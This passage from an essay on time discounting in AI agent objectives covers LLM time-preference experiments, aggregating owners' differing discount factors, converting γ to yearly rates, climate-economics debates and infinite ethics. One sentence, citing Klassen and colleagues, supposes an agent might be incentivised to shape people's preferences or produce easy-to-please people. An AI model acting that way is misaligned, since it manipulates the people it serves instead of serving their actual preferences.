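With hyperbolic discounting, endless tasks need an approximation because the weight of each day relative to the day before approaches 1, so the Bellman update no longer contracts. The agent follows the chosen discount curve up to a planning horizon and then switches to a stationary policy with a constant γ. A proven bound limits how much value the agent can lose by switching.

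When rewards are uncertain, the shape of the discount curve can move agents with different attitudes to risk in opposite directions. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid commits to one of six targets. The nearest pays 40 or nothing with equal chances, and the next pays 70 or nothing but takes two more moves. An agent that maximises the expected discounted reward chooses the 70 with exponential weights (γ = 0.8) and the 40 with hyperbolic weights. Changing to hyperbolic weights makes the two risk-averse agents in the example choose a more distant target than before. Hyperbolic weights fall faster than exponential ones at first but more slowly later, and the distant targets are safer.

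### The time preferences of language models

An agent built on a language model may have picked up time preferences in training that differ from the objective its developer wrote down. Researchers look for these preferences with the kind of question psychologists ask people. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4o chose between $1,000 immediately and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after one to sixty months. The amounts at which it became willing to wait followed a hyperbola closely and an exponential curve poorly. Hyperbolas also fitted better as models got larger. However, the main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

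Newer measurements suggest that such inconsistency is common. A model should be more willing to wait when the payment for waiting is larger and less willing when the delay is longer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models tested, including several that reason before answering, did not follow this pattern. It makes little sense to ask whether models discount hyperbolically or exponentially if a larger reward at the same date doesn't reliably make them more willing to wait.

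Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire and found that language models were much more patient than people. They estimated the hyperbolic discount rate k at about 0.013 per day for people and below 0.005 for the models, so a payment loses half its value after about 77 days for people and after more than 200 for the models. They leave open whether a hyperbola is the right curve for language models. Step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more impatient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

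They also tested whether models respect a deadline. The money had to arrive within one to five years, and the models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Only the smaller sum could arrive in time, but the 4-billion-parameter model chose the larger one about half the time. Its choice depended on the order of the options, and the size of the larger sum made almost no difference. Among 30 models, only commercial ones such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

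One explanation is that models imitate people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) describes a model that preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, but preferred the 20 cents to 16 cents in one week. The model explained its choice by referring to the way people commonly discount. At a constant discount rate, such a choice would make money a year away worth only 2 to 6 per cent of its face value, which seems unlikely to be anyone's considered view. A model's account of its own choice is weak evidence about what caused it, but other results also suggest imitation. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked models of the GPT-4 generation questions from psychology about risk and time preferences. The more advanced or larger models gave more human-like answers, which Bini and colleagues suspect comes partly from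 training on human feedback.

Questionnaire answers may also be a poor guide to what an agent will do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) measured how much weight models gave to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Preferences estimated from standard questions did not consistently predict the models' choices in three games about shared resources. Preferences estimated from one game helped somewhat to predict choices in the others.

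Abels and colleagues also separate two reasons why an agent may neglect the future. Their statistical model has a discount factor, which measures how much the agent values later results, and a probability that the agent looks only one step ahead. A developer who wants a patient agent has to know which one is the cause, because raising the discount factor γ in the objective doesn't help an agent that fails to foresee consequences. The evidence so far favors testing an agent on long tasks like the ones it will perform, since its answers to questions about hypothetical money change with how the questions are worded.

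### When people discount differently

An agent that serves several people needs a way to combine their preferences. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that if each person's preferences and the group's all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

This result conflicts with time consistency if people discount at different rates. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example of an agent with two objectives. Each day the agent either plays, for a reward of 0.5 discounted at γ = 0.5, or works, for a reward of 0.3 discounted at γ = 0.9.

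| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work every day after that. But if the agent recalculates the values each day, it gets the same table and plays again, so it plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

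Pitis proves that no weighting avoids the problem in general. Suppose Alice and Bob share an agent, and only Bob has a preference between two plans. The group's preference between them then depends only on Bob's. If both plans start a day later, the difference between them shrinks by Bob's discount factor, so the group must be using his factor. By the same argument, the group must use Alice's factor when only she has a preference. A consistent group can use both factors only if they are equal.

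Letting the agent remember its past solves the problem. In the example, the agent has to know that it has already had its day of play, so the combined reward can't depend only on the current state and action. Pitis adds this memory with one extra parameter for each objective.

### Two owners and one hotel

Alice and Bob's problem remains even if they agree completely about what is good. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, suppose that the two own a hotel that pays each of them $3 million a year. They can renovate it once. In the year they renovate, each pays $1 million and receives nothing, and in every later year each receives $6 million. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3.

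If they wait k years before renovating, the plan is worth 9 + 2 × (2/3)ᵏ to Alice and 4.5 − 2.5 × (1/3)ᵏ to Bob, in millions.

| Years before renovating | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice wants to renovate at once and Bob never wants to. The sum is highest if they wait exactly two years. In the first year of waiting, Bob gains 1.67 and Alice loses 0.67. In a third year, Bob would gain only 0.19 and Alice would lose 0.30, because Bob's weight on the future falls faster than Alice's.

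No single γ makes this plan the only best one. Compared with doing nothing, renovating leaves each owner 4 worse off in the first year and 3 better off in every later year. With one discount factor, it is best to renovate at once if γ is above 4/7 and never to renovate if γ is below 4/7. At exactly 4/7, every date is equally good.

Since the owners receive the same rewards, the sum is equivalent to one objective that weights year t by the average of (2/3)ᵗ and (1/3)ᵗ. Each year's weight relative to the year before rises from 0.5 to 0.56, then 0.6, and approaches 2/3. The combined preference therefore becomes more patient further into the future, as in hyperbolic discounting, and can reverse in the same way. An agent that restarts the calculation every year always finds it best to wait two more years, so it never renovates.

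The agent has to count the years, even though nothing about the hotel changes while it waits. A policy that looks only at the current state can do no better than 13.50 if it always makes the same choice. Choosing at random helps a little. If the agent puts off the renovation with probability 3/4 each year, the expected sum is 13.67. (Bahmani and colleagues print this probability as 1/4, which would give 13.25.)

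Bahmani and colleagues prove that in every finite MDP of this kind, some policy that depends only on the state and the number of steps so far achieves the highest possible sum without randomising. The less patient people's weights eventually become too small to matter. After ten years, Bob's weight is 1/1,024 of Alice's. From some date on, the agent can therefore stop counting steps and follow a fixed policy that is best for the most patient person and breaks ties in favour of the next most patient.

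An algorithm can find the full policy in polynomial time unless two of the discount factors are extremely close together. Policies that ignore the date are simpler but harder to find. Deciding whether any of them can reach a given sum is NP-hard, even with two people who receive identical rewards, so no fast general method is known.

How to treat the disagreement depends on why Alice and Bob have different discount factors. If they expect the hotel to survive for different lengths of time, they disagree about a fact. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, so they should first agree on the risk, and then one discount factor may be enough. If they differ in how much they care about later years, evidence about the hotel won't settle the disagreement. Pitis observes that a single "objective" time preference would remove the conflict, but the agent would then act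 on preferences that its owners don't have.

Discounting from a fixed date also favors some people over others. In year ten Bob may care about the present as much as he did at the start, but the agent gives his wishes almost no weight. Pitis proposes historical discounting, which gives up some time consistency to treat later generations more fairly.

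## Work out what the objective says about future people

Setting γ to 0.999 for a warehouse agent can give people who are not born yet almost no weight, even if the owner never thought about them. To tell whether it does, we need to know what the rewards measure, how long a step lasts and why the owner chose that γ. Objectives without discounting need a similar check, because they can also favor some people over others.

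### Whose welfare the reward measures

If the reward only counts parcels, the discount factor γ needn't reflect a view about people. Rawat describes a difference between fields that makes it easy to read too much or too little into γ. Economists treat it as part of a person's preferences, which they try to estimate from behavior. Reinforcement learning researchers often treat it as a tuning parameter chosen for mathematical convenience.

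In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) doubts that such an objective can be morally neutral. Roff argues that a reinforcement learning agent reasons like a hedonistic act utilitarian, who judges every act by how much pleasure it produces. Both choose the action with the best consequences, both take their measure of the good from outside, and in both cases people dispute how far ahead to look. The calculations have the same form, but utilitarianism also requires the total to include everyone's welfare, which a count of parcels leaves out.

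A reward that leaves people out gives future people no weight at any γ. Suppose the agent saves money by storing solvent in drums that will leak in fifty years. If the reward counts only parcels, raising γ doesn't protect the future neighbors. If the owner adds a penalty for each person harmed, γ sets how much the neighbors count, as it did for the warehouse's future workers.

An agent might also affect how many people there will be. Greaves notes in *Discounting for climate change* that the standard debate takes the future population as given. An objective that adds up everyone's welfare even when the agent's choices change the population commits the designer to total utilitarianism. For example, ten billion people with a welfare of 5 each have a total of 50 billion, while six billion with a welfare of 8 each have 48 billion. The sum favors the larger population and the average favors the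 smaller one, whatever the discount factor.

### Converting γ to a yearly rate

If an agent takes N steps a year, a reward one year away has a weight of γᴺ. With daily steps, that reward keeps about 2.6 per cent of its weight if γ = 0.99, and about 69 per cent if γ = 0.999.

Economists usually write the weight on welfare t years away as e^(−δt), where δ is the yearly rate of pure time preference. This matches discounting by γ at each of N steps a year if δ = −N ln γ, which is roughly N(1 − γ) when γ is close to 1. The daily γ of 0.999 therefore corresponds to a δ of about 37 per cent a year.

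Economists debating climate policy use far lower rates. The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change, set δ at 0.1 per cent. The economist William Nordhaus, who criticised the report, used 1.5 per cent in his model at the time. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed over 200 academics who had published on discounting. The most common answer for δ was zero, the median was 0.5 per cent and the mean was 1.1 per cent.

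| Yearly rate δ | Weight after 100 years | γ for daily steps | 1 − γ for one-second steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Stern) | 90% | 0.9999973 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.5% (median expert) | 61% | 0.9999863 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1.1% (mean of experts) | 33% | 0.9999699 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1.5% (Nordhaus) | 22% | 0.9999589 | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

An agent with one-second steps may be unable to use any of these rates. Neural-network software often stores numbers in a 32-bit format, in which the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so it would round every γ in the last column to exactly 1. Even the largest γ below 1 in this format gives a reward one year away only 15 per cent of the weight of an immediate reward.

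Because γ applies per step, a hardware upgrade that lets the agent act ten times as often multiplies its yearly discount rate by ten. This lowers the weight of future people without anyone editing the objective.

An agent with γ = 1 and a last step has no yearly discount rate, because its weights stay at 1 until that step and then drop to zero.

### Separating wealth from time

The climate debate also uses an overall discount rate, which is easy to confuse with δ. Drupp and colleagues report this rate as 1.4 per cent for Stern and 4.5 per cent for Nordhaus. At those rates, preventing a dollar of damage a century from now is worth about 25 cents today to Stern and about 1 cent to Nordhaus.

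These are rates for consumption, meaning the goods and services people use. Economists connect them to δ with the Ramsey rule:

discount rate on consumption = δ + η × g,

where g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Stern's rate consists of 0.1 per cent for δ and 1.3 per cent for growth, with η = 1. More than nine-tenths of it therefore comes from the expectation that future people will be richer. Someone can discount future dollars in this way and still give future people's welfare full weight.

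If an agent's reward is in dollars or goods, its γ can reasonably include the growth term. If the reward measures welfare, γ shouldn't include it, because the reward already accounts for wealth. The growth term also depends on a forecast. If future people will be poorer, g is negative and the term raises the weight of later goods.

A discount rate based on average growth can be wrong even when the growth forecast is correct. Greaves points out that the standard framework treats everyone alive at the same time as equally rich, and calls this simplification "far from innocuous". If the solvent will poison a poor district in fifty years, the growing wealth of the rest of the country is no reason to discount the damage there.

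Experts can also agree on the overall discount rate while disagreeing about how much weight to give future people. In a survey by Drupp and colleagues, more than three-quarters of experts found a rate of 2 per cent acceptable. But that rate could come from δ = 0 with growth of 2 per cent and η = 1, or from δ = 2 per cent with no growth. The survey did not confirm the broad consensus for a δ of zero or nearly zero that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had described.

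### The reason for choosing γ

Once we remove the effect of wealth, we can ask why the remaining rate is above zero. It helps to ask the designer what would make them change it.

If the reason for discounting is that the rewards might end, evidence about that risk should change γ. Stern's 0.1 per cent rate, for example, represents the chance that humanity dies out in a given year. A daily γ of 0.999 implies a 31 per cent chance each year that the rewards stop. That might be realistic for a new business, but the people affected by its waste will probably still be there after it closes. When the reward measures welfare, the relevant risk is that those people won't exist, which may be much lower than the risk that the agent stops.

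If the designer chose a low γ to keep learning stable, a faster computer or a better algorithm should lead them to raise it. The low γ is a compromise rather than a moral view they endorse, but an agent trained with it may still neglect the future. The designer can limit the damage by training with one γ and judging the finished policy with another, based on the discount rate they would defend for the people affected.

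If the reason for discounting is that people are impatient, we need to ask whose impatience counts. A government might take its discount rate from financial markets, where people trade present money for later money, but people who are not born yet make no trades. The experts surveyed by Drupp and colleagues recommended giving more weight to justice towards future generations than to forecasts of market returns, although most thought both should count.

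### An AI government with impatient citizens

*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) appeals to impatience in its definition of alignment. It considers an agent that sets policies such as tax rates and public spending. At each step, the agent's reward is a measure of social welfare that combines everyone's utility. Depending on one parameter, this measure can be the average utility, the utility of the worst-off person, or another aggregate. The agent counts as aligned if and only if it always maximises the expected discounted sum of these rewards. The paper includes the discount factor "to model the fact that humans prefer immediate reward".

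The model assumes a fixed population with utility functions that never change. Since nobody is born or dies, the discount factor could represent how each person weighs their own present against their own future. But real tax and spending decisions affect several generations. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, people alive in a century would get about 5 per cent of the weight given to people alive today. The impatience of present citizens is a weak justification for that, because it is a preference about when they receive rewards in their own lives.

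Future people will presumably also be impatient about their own later years. To respect everyone's impatience equally, we could discount each person's welfare from birth. Someone born in 2100 would then have the same weight at age 20 as someone born in 2000 had at that age. This is awkward too, since in any given year the old would count for less than the young.

The social welfare measure that Berdoz and Wattenhofer use satisfies anonymity, so swapping two citizens' utilities within one step doesn't change it. The discounted sum doesn't preserve this equality between steps, because it gives later steps less weight. If we replaced the fixed population with successive generations, the same definition of alignment would weight contemporaries equally but give their descendants less weight.

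A low γ also has a technical advantage. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that an approximately aligned policy exists if the agent's model of society is accurate enough. To keep the loss within 5 per cent of the range of possible scores, the proof requires the model's error to be below 0.05² × (1 − γ)⁴/8 for every state and action. The error is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the true ones. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the permitted error 10,000 times smaller. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it doesn't show that a patient government is impossible. But it gives a designer who needs the guarantee a reason to choose a low γ that is unrelated to what citizens want.

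### A list of stakeholders

In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) allow discounting but do not require it. They want an AI system to satisfy different people at different times, and they measure how well each person has done at chosen dates. In their example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends. After every ten dinners it counts how often each friend has had their preferred kind of food, and the final score is the product of all these counts. The score treats each friend at each date as a separate individual and gives no preference to earlier dates.

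The objective covers a fixed list of five friends and gives no weight to anyone else. Adding a person who will be born later would make the product zero for every plan, because that person's count at the first check would be zero whatever the assistant did. To include future people, a designer would have to change the formula, for example by starting each person's count at birth.

Klassen and colleagues mention that economists study how to aggregate the utilities of different generations. They also warn that an AI system might influence people's preferences or the makeup of the population. Less varied preferences might be easier to satisfy, so an agent could have an incentive to produce people who are easy to please.

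### The case against discounting welfare

Some designers would defend pure time preference itself. Against them stands the impartial view of Sidgwick and Ramsey that the anonymity axiom expresses.

In a passage that Bostrom (2011) quotes in *Infinite Ethics*, Derek Parfit compared discounting harm over time with discounting it over distance. Distance often correlates with things that matter morally, such as how much we know about the effects of our acts, but nobody concludes that we should discount harm by some percentage per yard. Parfit thought a discount rate per year was no better justified.

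If effects in a century are less certain, we can give them lower probabilities. If people will be richer, we can account for that when we measure how much a dollar helps them. A discount rate used in place of these two adjustments will be wrong whenever the risk stays constant or the people affected stay poor.

### What equal weight can demand of the present

Critics of a zero rate reply that it can require extreme sacrifices. The Ramsey rule shows how large they can get. Suppose capital yields 4 per cent a year and all output comes from capital. If society saves a share s of its output, output and consumption grow by 4s per cent a year. Under the best plan, the Ramsey rule must hold with a discount rate on consumption equal to the yield, so

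4 = δ + η × 4s, or s = (4 − δ)/(4η).

| δ | η | Best share of output to save |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 97.5% |
| 1.5% | 1 | 62.5% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 49% |
| 1.5% | 2 | 31% |

The economist Partha Dasgupta made this kind of objection to the Stern Review, whose values are in the first row. The present generation would live on 2.5 per cent of its output so that richer generations could be richer still. If δ is exactly zero and η is 1, there is no best share of output to save, because any higher share below 100 per cent eventually gives a larger total, but saving everything leaves nothing to consume.

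One reply to the objection, also shown in the table, is to raise η from 1 to 2, which halves the sacrifice without giving anyone less weight because of when they were born. A higher η means caring more about the difference between rich and poor, and the present generation is the poor one in this model. If 49 per cent still seems too high, one can raise η further or question the model, which has a constant yield forever and no technical progress. The objection therefore counts against a combination of assumptions, and critics and defenders of discounting disagree about which one to change.

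Another reply is that the plan is best but no one has to carry it out. Greaves separates the theory of the good, which ranks outcomes, from the theory of the right, which determines what people ought to do. On some views, people may give extra weight to themselves and those close to them even when another act would have better results. On others, future people have rights that a larger total can't override.

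This distinction disappears in an agent that only maximises its objective, because the agent pursues whatever ranks highest. Designers who want to protect present people from extreme demands have to specify that protection. They could, for example, add a constraint that the plan may not reduce anyone's consumption below some minimum. Such a constraint can protect people at every date, including the future people whom a discount rate would leave unprotected.

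### Special obligations and Koopmans's argument

Parents may care more about their children than about strangers, and many people think they should. Perhaps a society may likewise favor its own members over people in the distant future. This would justify some difference in weight, but a constant discount rate matches that difference poorly. At 1.5 per cent a year, people alive now get about 4.5 times the weight of people in a hundred years. The same ratio holds between people in 300 years and people in 400 years, although our ties to those two groups hardly differ.

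It is also unclear whose ties an agent should have. If it serves a town for two centuries, each generation of residents can claim special treatment while they are alive. An agent that favors the current residents will keep changing its plans, as the hotel's owners did when they restarted their calculation every year. If it instead keeps the weights it set on its first day, it will remain partial to people who have died.

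Defenders of discounting can also appeal to Koopmans, whose argument doesn't depend on sacrifices or ties. He showed that any complete ranking that satisfies continuity, stationarity and Pareto must be impatient. If those axioms are requirements of rational choice, impartiality over time is ruled out. But discounted sums satisfy the axioms at any positive rate, even one in a billion a year, so the axioms can't justify 1.5 per cent or a daily γ of 0.999. And someone who is more confident of impartiality than of continuity can give up continuity, or leave some streams unranked. Deciding which requirement to drop takes a further moral argument, because the theorem shows only that they conflict.

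### People whom the average leaves out

A designer who rejects discounting might use the average reward over endless time, which no finite number of losses can change. If humanity eventually dies out, this average is therefore the same however well or badly everyone's lives go.

An infinite population causes a different problem. Bostrom notes that, according to current cosmology, the universe probably contains infinitely many happy and unhappy people. An agent that can affect only finitely many of them can't change the average, so by that standard preventing a genocide is no better than causing one. Bostrom says the undiscounted total has the same problem.

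Bostrom doesn't think an agent can avoid this problem by counting only the effects of its own actions, even though those effects seem to be finite. A reasonable agent should give some probability to current physics being wrong and its actions affecting infinitely many people. However small that probability is, the expected value of the agent's effects may again be undefined.

### When order changes the ranking

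The overtaking criterion counts every gain but, like the hyperreal values, depends on the order in which we add the rewards. Bostrom shows what this can mean with a hotel that has infinitely many rooms and one guest in each. At first, the guests in two of every three rooms are happy:

- Before: (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, ...)
- After: (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, ...)

The guests can get from the first arrangement to the second just by changing rooms. Nobody arrives or leaves, and everyone is as happy as before. But if we compare the arrangements room by room, the second is worse, because some rooms have lost a happy guest and none has gained one.

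The Pareto axiom for reward streams compares times in the same way. If the same people are alive at each time under both plans, an improvement at one time is an improvement for someone. If the plans differ in when people are born, one stream can be better at some times and worse at none even though no one is better off. Bostrom says this conflicts directly with classical utilitarianism, in which only people's welfare matters, but that other theories might accept it as a minor concession.

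Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, look for a ranking that ignores the order of people. Their axiom of permutation invariance requires two options to keep the same ranking if we relabel the people in both in the same way. It doesn't require an option to tie with its own relabelled version, the requirement that made unrestricted anonymity conflict with Pareto.

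To see its effect, suppose plan A makes everyone happy except every third person to be born, and plan B makes only every third person happy. Overtaking ranks A higher. Permutation invariance, together with Pareto, leaves the two plans unranked:

1. Both groups of happy people are infinite, so we can relabel everyone in a way that exchanges the groups. This turns A into B and B into A. If A were better than B, B would also have to be better than A, which is impossible. For the same reason, B can't be better than A.
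2. Suppose A and B tie. Make one happy person in A unhappy, and call the result A⁻. By Pareto, A⁻ is worse than A, so it is also worse than B.
3. The happy people in A⁻ are still infinitely many, so another relabelling exchanges A⁻ and B. Now B must be worse than A⁻, which contradicts the previous step.

Goodman and Lederman add an axiom about mixing two options with a third in equal proportions, and consider options with finitely many welfare levels. They prove that the most decisive ranking with all three properties adds up each person's difference in welfare between two options. It ranks the options only if the sign of the sum doesn't depend on the order of addition. If infinitely many people gain and infinitely many lose, it leaves the options unranked, even if each gain is a thousand times as large as each loss.

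Suppose each number in our earlier streams is the welfare of a different person. This ranking still puts tidying the warehouse, (0, 2, 2, 2, ...), above leaving it in disarray, (1, 1, 1, ...), because only one person loses. It also ranks sustainable use of the forest above any plan for clearing it. But it doesn't rank careful packing, (2, 2, 2, ...), against alternating between rushing and tidying, (3, 0, 3, 0, ...), although careful packing has the higher average.

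### When clocks disagree

Wilkinson argues in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* that we can't ignore position altogether, because in an infinite universe a theory that adds up value without regard to when things happen can't compare any of the outcomes we might have to choose between in practice. But in physics, when things happen depends on the observer. Observers moving at different speeds measure different lengths of time between the same events, and they can disagree about which of two distant events came first.

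Wilkinson's example is a civilisation on the planet Erid that will last forever. If you visit, your spacecraft will set the planet moving very slightly, but all its people will live exactly the same lives. Suppose we rank the two outcomes by adding up the value inside ever-larger regions of space and time. The total stays higher for whichever version of the planet we treat as at rest. Neither choice is more correct, so the method gives no absolute answer to whether the visit made things worse.

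Wilkinson observes that discounting has the same problem. Suppose two people are born sixty years apart on one planet. An observer who passes at four-fifths of the speed of light measures a hundred years between the births. At a discount rate of 1.5 per cent a year, the second person has 41 per cent of the first one's weight by the planet's clocks and 22 per cent by the observer's. If each agent used its own clock, it could make an outcome better by speeding up, which Wilkinson calls absurd.

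Wilkinson's repair uses the spacetime interval, a measure of separation that all observers agree on. In units where light travels one unit of distance per unit of time, its square is distance² − time². The method adds up differences in value over growing regions defined by this interval. Regions around some points contain infinite value, so the method uses only starting points for which the sums are finite, such as points in the agent's past. The two outcomes on Erid tie under this method. Wilkinson extends the idea to the curved spacetime of general relativity and expects it to work in most realistic cases, but has not proved this.

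A reward stream that arrives at a single machine avoids the problem, because all observers agree on the order of events there. The problem arises when an objective sums the welfare of people who are far apart and moving relative to each other, such as settlers around different stars. On Earth the effect is tiny. Travelling at airliner speed changes the measured length of a century by about a thousandth of a second.
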